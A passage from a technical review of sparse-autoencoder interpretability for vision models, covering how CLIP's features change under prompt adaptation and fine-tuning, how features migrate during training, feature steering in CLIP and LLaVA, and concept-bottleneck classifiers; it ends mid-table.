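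The patch activations show where in the photograph each feature is active. Lim and colleagues score each feature on a whole image by counting the tokens where its activation is above 0.2. They then rank the features most typical of a class by summing these counts over all photographs of that class.

The same hen feature was active on the bird in two pictures with different styles, while features for "yellow" and "net" were each active in only one. Another feature responds to the written word "MILK", and several respond to both a word and pictures of the thing it names, such as a tooth or a cupcake. These word features are better evidence than the graffiti feature that an encoder can represent what a piece of text says.

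To test whether the features affect CLIP's decisions, Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and classified ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 68.25% with the original activations, 64.82% with the reconstruction from all features, and 0.1%, which is chance level, with every feature ablated. The reconstruction from all features also lowered CLIP's contrastive loss, from 1.962 to 1.885, even though accuracy was worse.

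Ablating the features most typical of each class lowered accuracy sharply, while ablating the same number of random features, or of features common across the dataset, made little difference until the number was large. The class-typical features were apparently chosen using each photograph's true class, which makes the effect look stronger than it would if the class were unknown. Even so, the contrast with random features is good evidence that class information is concentrated in relatively few features.

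### New prompts, old features

The adaptation method in the study, MaPLe, leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen. It adds a few learnable tokens to the inputs and early layers of both the image and text encoders, and trains them on a handful of labelled photographs per class. Lim and colleagues applied PatchSAE to CLIP before and after this training on 11 datasets. For each class, they compared the features that were most active before and after. To count as newly prominent, a feature had to rise from a low rank to a high one, with the cut-offs based on the top 100 and the top 50. These are the results for five of the datasets, with normalised feature counts averaged over classes:

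| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Prominent in both | No longer prominent | Newly prominent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 66.6% | 81.1% | 10.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet | 69.9% | 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

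Adaptation raised accuracy on Flowers102 by almost 32 percentage points, with practically no change in which features were prominent. Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from *remapping*, in which the adapted model connects features that CLIP already had to the right classes. They also compared the original and adapted models with only the top few features of each class switched on. The adapted model classified more photographs correctly with the same number of features, and in some examples only the adapted model was correct even though both used the same features.

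The accuracy figures also support this. MaPLe was trained on only half the classes in each dataset. Averaged over the 11 datasets, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 75.8% on those classes, but only from 69.4% to 69.5% on the other half. If the new tokens had improved CLIP's perception of flowers or textures in general, the untrained classes should have benefited too.

EuroSAT is the main exception, with more than a third of its prominent features not prominent before adaptation. DTD falls in between. Even the newly prominent features aren't new to CLIP, because PatchSAE learned all of them from the original model. The table therefore can't show a concept that only the adapted model has.

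Lim and colleagues tested whether the dictionary transfers by training a second SAE on a version of CLIP adapted to ImageNet. The ablation results were similar with either SAE, but PatchSAE was also trained on ImageNet, so this is weak evidence that the dictionary transfers to the satellite images in EuroSAT. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* studied CLIP adapted with LoRA, which adds small, trainable updates to a model's weights. It found that an SAE trained on the original CLIP became less reliable on the adapted one as the images became less like ImageNet, and that retraining the SAE recovered much of the loss. MaPLe doesn't change CLIP's weights, so it may affect the dictionary less, but I would still trust the feature counts least on EuroSAT.

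It is also unclear where the remapping happens. PatchSAE reads activations from the image encoder's second-to-last layer, and MaPLe also changes the text encoder, which produces the vectors for the class names. Changing those vectors could change the predictions without changing any image features. Combining the adapted text encoder with the original image encoder would show how much of the gain comes from the text encoder.

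### How features form during training

A CLIP model already has features before it is adapted. To study how features first arise, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet's class labels for 300 epochs and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained a separate SAE with 960 features on the CLS token at each layer of each checkpoint.

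To follow a feature, they record how strongly it fires on each of 50,000 test photographs. They then look for a similar pattern at every other layer and checkpoint in two ways. The first applies the feature's own SAE there. The second searches that location's SAE for the best-matching feature g. They keep the higher of the two rank correlations:

similarity = max(ρ(f, f applied there), maxⱼ ρ(f, gⱼ))

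The frozen SAE misses a feature whose direction has changed, and the search fails if the other SAE happened not to learn the feature. Taking the maximum makes a false disappearance less likely but a false match more likely, because the search picks the best of 960 candidates.

A feature counts as present in a layer if its similarity there differs from its starting point by more than half its best score. Järve and colleagues calculate the feature's centre, which is the average layer at which it is present, giving somewhat more weight to layers with higher similarity. If a feature is present equally in layers 7, 8 and 9 early on, and in layers 5, 6 and 7 later, its centre has moved from 8 to 6. They call a shift of more than one layer *migration*, provided the feature isn't spread across much of the network.

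Most feature migration happened early in training and went towards the input. In the regions with the strongest movement, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. No more than 4% of the features from any layer and checkpoint migrated deeper. Features found at epochs 100, 200 and 300 could mostly be traced back to layers beyond the fourth early in training, and had since moved one to three layers towards the input. Features in deep layers stabilized sooner than those in shallow layers. But many features found in the middle and deep layers at the start of training didn't last long, while some from the shallow layers persisted through most of training.

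The features also became more specific. In the sample that Järve and colleagues sorted by type, a single ImageNet class clearly dominated 8% of active features at epoch 1, 27% at epoch 100 and 33% at epoch 300. These class-specific features didn't migrate noticeably more or less than the others.

One explanation for the movement towards the input is that the network learns to compute useful features in fewer steps. Another is that attention learns to bring information from the patches into the CLS token in earlier layers. Many features would then become detectable in the CLS token at those layers, even if the patch tokens had carried the same information all along. Repeating the analysis on patch tokens would help distinguish between these explanations.

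The relative threshold is a further weakness, because a feature whose best match elsewhere is only 0.2 counts as present wherever the similarity exceeds 0.1. Training a second SAE on the same layer and checkpoint with a different seed would show how high the similarity is when the encoder has not changed. The results also come from one small architecture, and Järve and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

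### When fine-tuning breaks the dictionary

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, did study fine-tuning that updates all the weights of CLIP's image encoder. They trained a TopK SAE on the final image vectors of the original CLIP ViT-B/16, with 2,048 features and 16 active per image. Then they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet in several ways and applied the frozen SAE to each result:

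| Model | Variance unexplained | Feature overlap with original |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 22% | 1.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 128% | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 65% | 0.43 |
| L2 penalty | 23% | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 25% | 0.78 |

SAE-FT is the new method. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, and the L2 penalty discourages any change in the image vectors. After plain fine-tuning, the unexplained variance is over 100%, so the SAE's reconstructions are worse than using the average vector for every image.

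Morelli and colleagues interpret the overlap of 0.19 as the loss of about 80% of CLIP's concepts. That goes too far, because a dictionary that fits this badly can't show which concepts are left. Their own tests on other datasets also make such a large loss unlikely. When an ImageNet-tuned CLIP classified four simpler image collections using the original text vectors, its average accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 86.7% for the original. (The fine-tuned figure comes from another group's experiments.)

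A separate similarity measure that ignores rotations and uniform scaling also dropped from 1 to 0.40, so the encoder did more than rotate its vectors. But stretching some directions and shrinking others would also lower this measure without destroying any information.

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of change in a small convolutional network that learned several tasks in sequence. After a new task, many features from an earlier one seemed to have vanished. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the network's new activations to its old ones and applied the old SAE to the result. This recovered many of the missing features, and almost all of them in a two-task test with one training method that discourages forgetting. The map can only use information that is still in the activations, so those features were hidden rather than erased, though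 the network itself may no longer use them.

Some forgetting may remain even with a new classifier. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on five pairs of classes in turn and fitted one crosscoder to all five stages, so that they didn't have to rely on a dictionary from any single stage. The vectors for important features mostly became shorter during training. When the researchers built a new classifier from the features' current directions, accuracy recovered well only for the first pair. They call the results preliminary, and a different crosscoder might give different results. Fitting a linear map from fine-tuned CLIP to the original would show which of these cases the fine-tuned model resembles.

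### Using the dictionary during fine-tuning

SAE-FT uses the frozen SAE to limit what fine-tuning can change. Let r be an image's original vector and r′ its vector during fine-tuning, with feature activations s and s′. The loss is

classification loss + λ₁‖(r′ − r) − D(s′ − s)‖² + λ₂(1/n) Σ |s′ₖ|

where the last sum covers only the features that were inactive for that image in the original model. It penalises new features, but leaves the model free to strengthen or weaken the old ones. Since a TopK SAE always has 16 features active, discouraging new ones pushes the model to keep the same 16.

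The middle term discourages changes to the part of each vector that the SAE can't reconstruct. D(s′ − s) is the change in the SAE's reconstruction, so the whole expression equals e′ − e, the change in its reconstruction error. Morelli and colleagues describe the term as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary, but 2,048 directions almost certainly span all 512 dimensions of the vector, so that constraint would rule out nothing.

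In one example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and its schooner feature was the strongest. After SAE-FT, the model classified the image correctly. The pirate ship feature was stronger, and the schooner feature was still active.

The researchers compared accuracy on ImageNet with average accuracy on four related test sets, which contain artistic renditions, sketches, unusually difficult photographs and newly collected ones:

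| Method | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| CAR-FT | 81.9% | 62.5% |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 63.7% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

FLYP, CaRot and StarFT fine-tune the text encoder as well, and CAR-FT uses it to guide the image encoder. SAE-FT matches or beats nearly all of these methods without using text in either way, and adds only about 5% to the computing time. But its lead over the simple L2 penalty is 0.1 percentage points, about the same as the variation between its runs, and the two methods tied at 87.8% on the four simpler collections. Most of the benefit evidently comes from keeping the vectors close to the originals, which doesn't require a dictionary.

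The strongest evidence for the SAE comes from iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs on which the original CLIP does poorly. On its shifted test set, SAE-FT had an F1 score of 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the L2 penalty, although SAE-FT's score varied by about 1.6 between runs. Allowing a model to reweight its features may help more when the model has to change a lot.

The choice of SAE matters more than the choice between these two penalties. Accuracy on the artistic renditions fell from 78.5% to 72.0% with 32 active features instead of 16, and to 76.0% with a dictionary twice as large. Morelli and colleagues did not retune the penalties for these SAEs, so some of the drop may be avoidable.

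In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) apply a similar idea to a vision transformer that learns ten groups of classes in sequence. After each group, they train a new SAE and work out which small changes to each stored image's vector would most affect its active features. Later training penalises changes in those directions. Accuracy was 3 to 12 percentage points higher than with the best conventional method, though they also stored more data than the conventional methods did. Their main experiments used SAEs with fewer features than the vectors have dimensions, so the method doesn't seem to need a large dictionary of readable concepts.

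### Do the results agree?

Lim and colleagues found that CLIP's features hardly change during adaptation, while Morelli and colleagues found that the dictionary stops working altogether. The results differ probably because the types of adaptation differ. Lim and colleagues used MaPLe, which freezes the weights and learns a few extra tokens, while Morelli and colleagues used plain fine-tuning, which updated the whole image encoder for ten epochs. The remapping finding therefore applies to prompt-based adaptation, not to fine-tuning in general.

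SAE-FT's features are mostly the old ones with new strengths, but this is weak evidence for a second case of remapping, because its loss rewards that outcome and the overlap of 0.78 was measured with the same SAE that guided the training. Its accuracy is more informative. SAE-FT mostly reuses CLIP's features and still did better on ImageNet than plain fine-tuning, which was free to change everything, so the large changes in plain fine-tuning don't seem to be necessary for that task. The same may not hold for satellite images, because ImageNet's classes are mostly things CLIP had already learned to recognise.

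Järve and colleagues' results neither support nor contradict this, because they describe a network learning from scratch. They found that features settle as training continues, which is consistent with the idea that a trained encoder has a stable set to reuse. But a network that is stable under its original training can still change quickly when the task changes.

A direct comparison would involve adapting the same CLIP model to EuroSAT with MaPLe, LoRA and full fine-tuning, then training several new SAEs on the original model and on each adapted one. Features that appear repeatedly in an adapted model's SAEs but never in the original's would be candidates for new concepts. If a linear classifier on the original activations could already detect what those features respond to, adaptation would only have made the information easier to use.

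## Can editing features steer encoders and multimodal models?

With an SAE, researchers can test a feature directly by changing it while the model processes an image and seeing how the output changes. Unlike fine-tuning, this leaves the model's weights alone. If a feature carries information about blue feathers, turning it down should make a classifier treat a blue bird as some other bird. People could also use such edits to control a model, but this is harder because the edit must also leave everything else unchanged.

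### The arithmetic of an edit

Stevens and colleagues edit the activations of a frozen encoder in six steps:

1. Encode the activation vector x as feature activations f, and decode these to get the reconstruction x̂.
2. Record the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change the chosen feature's activation from fₖ to fₖ′.
4. Decode the changed activations to get x̂′.
5. Add the error back, x′ = x̂′ + e.
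6. Run the rest of the model on x′ and compare the output with the original.

Most of this cancels. Changing one feature changes the reconstruction by (fₖ′ − fₖ)dₖ, where dₖ is the feature's direction, so

x′ = x + (fₖ′ − fₖ)dₖ

The whole procedure therefore adds a multiple of one direction to the original vector. Researchers call a direction used this way a *steering vector*, and there are simpler ways to get one than training an SAE.

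Ablating feature k subtracts fₖdₖ, its activation times its decoder direction, from a patch's representation. *From Activation to Intervention* instead multiplies the activation by γ, which adds (γ − 1)fₖdₖ. Both edits leave a patch unchanged if the feature is inactive there. Setting the activation to a fixed value α adds (α − fₖ)dₖ, which changes nearly every patch, including those that don't contain the concept. Li used ablation to compare SAEs because it has no strength parameter to tune.

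The error term matters because the error is often larger than the edit. If an SAE explains 75% of the variance, the error is about half as long (√0.25) as the vector's typical distance from the average. If that distance is 10, leaving out the error moves the vector by 5, while ablating a feature of strength 2 moves it by only 2. Most of the change in the output could then come from the reconstruction rather than the edit. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. CLIP ViT-B/32 correctly classified 56.6% of the small photographs in Tiny-ImageNet, but three variants that relied on the SAE's reconstruction got only 30.6% to 39.5% right.

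Adding the error back also makes ablation incomplete when the autoencoder was trained with an L1 penalty. The penalty shrinks activations, so some of each active feature's direction stays in the error, and ablation doesn't remove it. If ablating a feature changes nothing, the concept may still matter to the model.

### Blue jays and sand

To test CLIP, Stevens and colleagues used the linear bird classifier from their web demo. In one example, they selected the wing of a blue jay, and the SAE's strongest feature there seemed to respond to blue feathers. When they suppressed it, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They give three more examples of this kind:

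| Photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

The new predictions make these examples more convincing. Damage to the activations could also have changed the answer, but it would have been less likely to change it from a yellow-chested kingbird to a grey-chested one.

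For DINOv2, a linear layer was trained to label each patch of a scene. Suppressing a sand feature in every patch of a beach photograph changed the sandy area's labels to "earth, ground" and "water" but hardly affected labels elsewhere. Suppressing a bed feature changed the bedspread's label to "table" and the pillows' label to "pillow". Suppressing a feature that seemed to represent cars also removed the label for a van, so "vehicle" might be a better name for that feature.

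Stevens and colleagues take the unchanged surroundings as evidence that the features work almost independently. If they set the sand feature to zero, though, the edit itself explains much of this result. A patch of sky where the feature is already inactive doesn't change at the edited layer, and only one layer remains in which attention could spread the effect. Pushing the feature to a negative value, which their demo allows, would be a stricter test because it changes the sky as well.

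All these results are qualitative. They show that editing a single feature can change a prediction in a sensible way, but Stevens and colleagues don't report how many edits they tried, how often the prediction changed as expected, or what happened when they suppressed another feature of similar strength.

### A controlled test on aircraft

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) adds the missing controls and finds much smaller effects. It uses ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network rather than a vision transformer, which sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid, and the SAE decomposes the vector for each square into 8,192 features.

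The study tests eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, it takes the 50 squares that activate it most and tests two interventions, blurring the photograph around the square and ablating the feature inside the network. The study doesn't add the reconstruction error back, but it compares each ablation with an unedited reconstruction, which also separates the effect of the edit from the SAE's errors.

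| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the 3 × 3 squares around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 region | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Ablate the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Ablate a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The features evidently mark parts of the image that matter to the prediction, but no single feature determines it. The difference is largest for a feature that responds to flap track fairings, the pods under a wing. Blurring the region around the fairings changed 54% of predictions, while ablating the feature lowered the correct class's score by just 0.012.

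Blurring a region removes much more information than ablating a single feature. A 3 × 3 region covers up to 18% of the grid, and blurring it disturbs every feature there. The SAE explains 99.8% of the variance, which usually takes many active features, so each one may carry only a small part of the evidence. Ablating groups of related features, which the paper suggests as future work, would show whether they matter together.

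The random-feature control is also weak, because a randomly chosen feature is probably inactive on most photographs, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. A better control would be to ablate another feature that is equally active in the same square.

The bird and aircraft results don't necessarily conflict. Stevens and colleagues show selected successes, and they could push features below zero. Their bird classifier is also less accurate, so a small change may flip its predictions more often.

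### How many features can steer CLIP?

Joseph and colleagues measured the effects of features on CLIP systematically. They compared each image with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and converted the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. Then they set one feature to a high value in all tokens and recorded how the probabilities changed. The feature's *steerability* is

S = Σ (p̃ᵥ − pᵥ)²

where pᵥ and p̃ᵥ are the probabilities of word v before and after the edit. The sum runs over all the words, and the result is averaged over images. If a feature moves all the probability to a single word that was unlikely before, S is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n such words, S is about n × (1/n)² = 1/n. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if S is above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten equally likely words.

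In a sample of 12,000 features from CLIP's last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed this threshold. About 100 pushed nearly all the probability to one word, as a "dragon" feature did. A feature labelled "apache" instead spread the probability over helicopter-related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

They also counted how many of the 5,000 words the features could strongly promote. A quarter of the SAE's features (about 12,300) together reached about 550 words, and a quarter of the layer's neurons (192) reached about 50. This helps anyone who wants a large choice of concepts, but the advantage comes from the size of the dictionary. The features reached 11 times as many words with 64 times as many units, so each neuron reached more words on average. Testing 12,300 random directions would show how much of the wider reach depends on what the SAE learned.

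A feature can also score high without having a single meaning. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5, five times the threshold. Conversely, a coherent feature that spread its probability evenly over 20 words for beaches would score 0.05 and fail. One of their features promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" with no single word dominant, and they suspect that the vocabulary lacked the right word.

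As a remedy, they propose averaging the promoted words' distances from the centre of the vocabulary. They report that this average correlates with how coherent features look, but it doesn't compare the promoted words with each other. If all the words lie at about the same distance from the centre, as in the case they use to justify the measure, "carrot" and "organization" score about the same as "sand" and "beach". The average similarity between pairs of promoted words would be a more direct measure of coherence.

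Joseph and colleagues set features to 150 because higher values changed nothing further. This plateau is expected at the last layer, because CLIP rescales its vectors. Once the added direction is long enough, the original photograph hardly affects the output. The score then mostly measures which words lie closest to the feature's direction, much like the nearest-word method of naming features, so it is weak evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength.

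### Steering LLaVA through its image encoder

The chatbot LLaVA passes an image through CLIP, converts the resulting tokens into a language model's input format, and has the language model write the answer. An edit inside CLIP can therefore change the answer without changing the language model. Pach and colleagues tried this in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, using a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features at layer 22 of CLIP.

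Setting one feature to a fixed value α in every image token can steer what LLaVA writes. In one example, LLaVA received a blank white image and a request for a short love poem. As the value of a pencil feature increased, the poem began to mention the attributes of pencils, and eventually it was only about pencils. Negative values suppressed concepts. As the value of a knife feature was lowered, LLaVA first mistook the knives on a cutting board for wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the board and the strawberries.

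In a larger test, they asked LLaVA to say in one word what the image showed while they set each of 1,000 features in turn to 100. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between that word and the 16 images that most activated the feature. On the blank image, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, ImageNet images had an average similarity of 0.185 with a random class name and 0.283 with the correct one.

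Pach and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 22% in view of the range between these bounds, but 22% is the gain relative to the unsteered score:

(0.259 − 0.212) / 0.212 ≈ 22%

(0.259 − 0.212) / (0.283 − 0.185) ≈ 48%

Steering therefore closed nearly half the gap in similarity between a random word and a correct one, a stronger result than the paper's wording suggests. Steering ten features on 1,000 ImageNet photographs instead raised the similarity from 0.211 to 0.263, closing 53% of the gap.

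Both tests used only features from the Matryoshka SAE's first group of 4,096, so they didn't cover the more specific features in later groups. The average also doesn't show how many features worked, since a few hundred very effective features and many useless ones could give the same result.

Pach and colleagues also don't add the reconstruction error back, so the language model receives an imperfect copy of every token as well as the edit. This probably doesn't explain the rise in similarity, since an imperfect copy shouldn't push the answer towards the chosen feature. But it could make LLaVA worse at describing the rest of the picture, and we couldn't tell that from a one-word answer.

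### What else changes?

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such side effects. They took 100 everyday photographs and tried to make a multimodal model stop mentioning an object or mention a different one instead. They used a language model to judge whether each edit had worked and whether the new description contained details not in the photograph.

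They compared Pach and colleagues' method and a version of PatchSAE with their own method, VISTA. VISTA doesn't use a vision SAE. It trains the layer that connects the encoder to the language model so that an SAE made for *text* can reconstruct the image tokens. The text SAE's features already have labels, so a user can subtract "cat" from the patches that show a cat, or add "dog" to them. These are the counts out of 100 photographs:

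| Method | Removed | Removed, with false details | Not removed | Replaced | Replaced, with false details | Not replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues, all tokens | 11 | 84 | 5 | 8 | 49 | 43 |
| Pach and colleagues, object's patches only | 24 | 23 | 53 | 23 | 14 | 63 |
| PatchSAE, object's patches only | 5 | 55 | 40 | 34 | 31 | 35 |
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 47 | 49 | 4 | 59 | 28 | 13 |
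| VISTA with CLIP | 18 | 4 | 78 | 7 | 4 | 89 |

Steering all of CLIP's tokens removed the object from 95 descriptions, but 84 of these gained false details. In one case, an attempt to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog produced a description of a person in a blue jacket standing by a fence. Restricting the edit to the object's patches caused fewer false details but failed more than half the time. CLIP spreads information about an object across the image, so the language model may still have received information about the object from the unedited patches.

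VISTA with DINOv2 did best, but about half of its successful removals also added false details. When Kravets and colleagues edited out a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting there. They suggest that subtracting a concept leaves a gap, which the language model fills with something plausible, while replacing the concept gives the model something definite to describe.

VISTA did badly with CLIP, the encoder behind all the vision SAEs in the comparison, and much of its success therefore depends on DINOv2. So the table doesn't show that text SAEs are better than vision SAEs in general. Comparing VISTA with a vision SAE on DINOv2 would be fairer. Running the unedited reconstruction through the same test would also help, because some of the false details may come from reconstruction error rather than the edit.

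Overlapping features probably cause side effects too. If two features' directions have a cosine of 0.3, raising one by 100 also raises the reading for the other by 30, which could be more than its normal activation. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that in language models, steering a feature that has many close neighbours in the dictionary also activates those neighbours. If they favour the same behaviour, weaker steering is enough to produce it. The near-duplicate features in vision dictionaries probably have the same effect.

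*From Activation to Intervention* edits the patch tokens of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 and uses a trained decoder to turn them back into a picture, which can reveal side effects that a caption would miss. To limit unintended changes, it edits only the patches that account for 80% of a feature's total activation, with a minimum of four. The resulting pictures can show the difference between features that fire on the same part of a bird, such as one for whether a pattern is present and another for how dense it is.

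The paper tested whether these edited pictures help explain a feature, a use of steering related to Ferrando and colleagues' blank-image method. The multimodal model GPT-5.6-Terra predicted which of two similar photographs would activate the feature more, where chance is 50%. For DINOv3 features on one bird collection, accuracy was 66.3% with top-activating photographs alone and 68.2% with the edited pictures added. Adding ordinary photographs that *didn't* activate the feature raised accuracy more, to 73.0%, and using all three kinds of image gave 74.8%. On ImageNet, adding the edited pictures to the top-activating photographs lowered accuracy for DINOv3 features from 74.7% to 71.4%. The edited pictures therefore seem most useful for fine distinctions.

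### Would a simpler steering vector work as well?

When the SAE's reconstruction error is added back, an edit only adds a direction to the activations, so an SAE is worth using only if it finds better directions than simpler methods do. The usual alternative, *difference in means*, subtracts the average activation for images without a concept from the average for images with it, and uses the result as the steering vector. This needs labelled examples of the concept but no dictionary. Kravets and colleagues credit Pach and colleagues with showing that SAE directions work better for both adding and removing concepts, but give no figures.

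Chatzoudis and colleagues compare the two approaches on image classification. Their basic method, VS2, strengthens every active feature in CLIP's CLS token by the same factor, rather than choosing which features to edit. It then adds the resulting change to the original vector and restores the vector's length. Across three datasets and two sizes of CLIP, this raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points without using labels.

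Their own analysis raises doubts about whether the SAE is responsible. If b is the decoder's offset, which is close to the average activation, the edited vector before rescaling is

x + α(x − b) − αe

With a perfect SAE, the reconstruction error e would be zero, and the method would only push each vector away from the average, which doesn't require a dictionary. The SAE contributes only through this error, so the important control is to subtract the average vector directly and see whether accuracy rises by the same amount.

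A second method, VS2++, is more selective. For each photograph, it finds similar ones in an unlabelled collection and has CLIP guess their classes. It then strengthens the features typical of neighbours in the same guessed class as the photograph and weakens those typical of the other neighbours. The plain alternative, called CLIP steering, doesn't use the SAE's features. Accuracy was as follows:

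| Dataset | CLIP version | No steering | Plain vector | SAE vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | ViT-B/16 | 64.0% | 79.0% | 79.1% |
| CUB (birds) | ViT-B/32 | 51.8% | 47.9% | 52.8% |
| CUB (birds) | ViT-B/16 | 55.1% | 54.0% | 57.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 56.6% | 74.1% | 72.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 61.1% | 76.8% | 76.9% |

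The SAE vector was clearly better on birds, clearly worse in one case, and about equal in the other three. This makes sense because the decoder is linear, so the SAE vector is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average reconstructions. That is close to an ordinary difference in means, but without the reconstruction error. Removing the error may reduce noise when the classes are as similar as bird species. It hurt for ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, where using the reconstruction also reduced accuracy the most.

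When Chatzoudis and colleagues gave VS2++ the neighbours' true labels instead of CLIP's predicted labels, its largest gain was 21.4 points, compared with 4.1 for VS2. They conclude that the features most useful for reconstructing an image aren't necessarily the most useful for classifying it. But the plain vector gained 20.2 points in the same setting, so most of the improvement came from the labels and neighbours rather than the dictionary.

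The comparison is also unsettled for language models. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, while Shone and Dunlap found that ordinary neurons steered about as well as trained methods. For vision, the most useful experiment would edit the same concept at the same layer using an SAE feature and a difference in means, with their success rates matched. Counting the false details each method adds would then show whether the SAE's direction is cleaner. Even if both performed equally well, an SAE would still be useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to label.

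## Can sparse features make image classifiers readable and editable?

A linear classifier trained on CLIP's vectors can be very accurate, but its weights apply to unnamed coordinates, so nobody can tell what its decisions are based on. A *concept bottleneck model* classifies images using only scores for named concepts, such as "spheres" or "corrosion". A person can see which concepts led to a decision and delete any that shouldn't have. The first of these models needed training images with every concept labelled by hand. Two methods from 2024 use CLIP to avoid this labelling, one starting from words and the other from an SAE's features.

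### Starting from words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe each image as a short weighted list of words. Their vocabulary has 15,000 entries, made up of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of web captions. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into a vector, and these vectors are the columns of a matrix C. For an image vector z, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

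‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

This is close to the loss of a basic SAE, but the dictionary is fixed in advance and there is no encoder to train. SpLiCE solves the problem separately for each image, usually selecting 5 to 20 words. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space, so the method first subtracts the average image vector from the images and the average word vector from the words, then rescales all the vectors to length 1.

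The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also doesn't represent antonyms as opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine similarity was 0.14 after centring, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a similarity of −1.

With 20 to 35 words per image, CLIP's accuracy without further training fell from 90% to 86% on one collection of objects, from 92% to 83% on another, and from 67% to 66% on scenes. ImageNet was harder because it has many animal species that no common phrase describes. Adding the class names to the vocabulary helped a lot, but it also allows a class to be explained by its own name, such as "American Staffordshire terrier".

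The words preserved far more classification accuracy than random directions did, but often reconstructed CLIP's image vectors no better. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture an image's meaning and leave out noise. But this kind of classification compares image vectors with text vectors, so a dictionary of text vectors keeps the part of the image vector that the test uses. The part left out could still contain visual information that isn't needed to match images to class names.

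They also trained classifiers on the word weights and report 95% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with only three words per image. This is hard to believe because in other work, ordinary linear classifiers on CLIP's full vectors score between 70% and 88% on the same dataset. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats SpLiCE mainly as a way to interpret CLIP, and the evidence for that use is stronger.

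Averaging the word weights over a class can reveal oddities in a dataset. "Lilac flowers" was prominent for monarch butterflies in ImageNet, and nearly half of the validation photographs of monarchs included purple flowers. In CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". The researchers found that at least 70 of the class's 600 photographs showed women in bikinis, underwear or less.

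### Starting from features

Discover-then-Name, the method by Rao and colleagues, reverses the order. It trains an SAE on CLIP's image vectors, gives each feature the nearest word as its name, and then trains a linear layer on the feature activations. The SAE's training data was CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and the same frozen SAE serves every classification task. The score for class c is

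score(c) = Σ wⱼ(c) fⱼ

where fⱼ is the activation of feature j and wⱼ(c) is its learned weight for that class. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus λ₂ Σ |wⱼ(c)|, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

In one example, the model recognises a ball pit from features named "colorful", "spheres" and "fence". The following numbers are made up, but they show how such a decision works:

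| Concept | Activation | Weight for "ball pit" | Contribution | Weight for "playground" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.40 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
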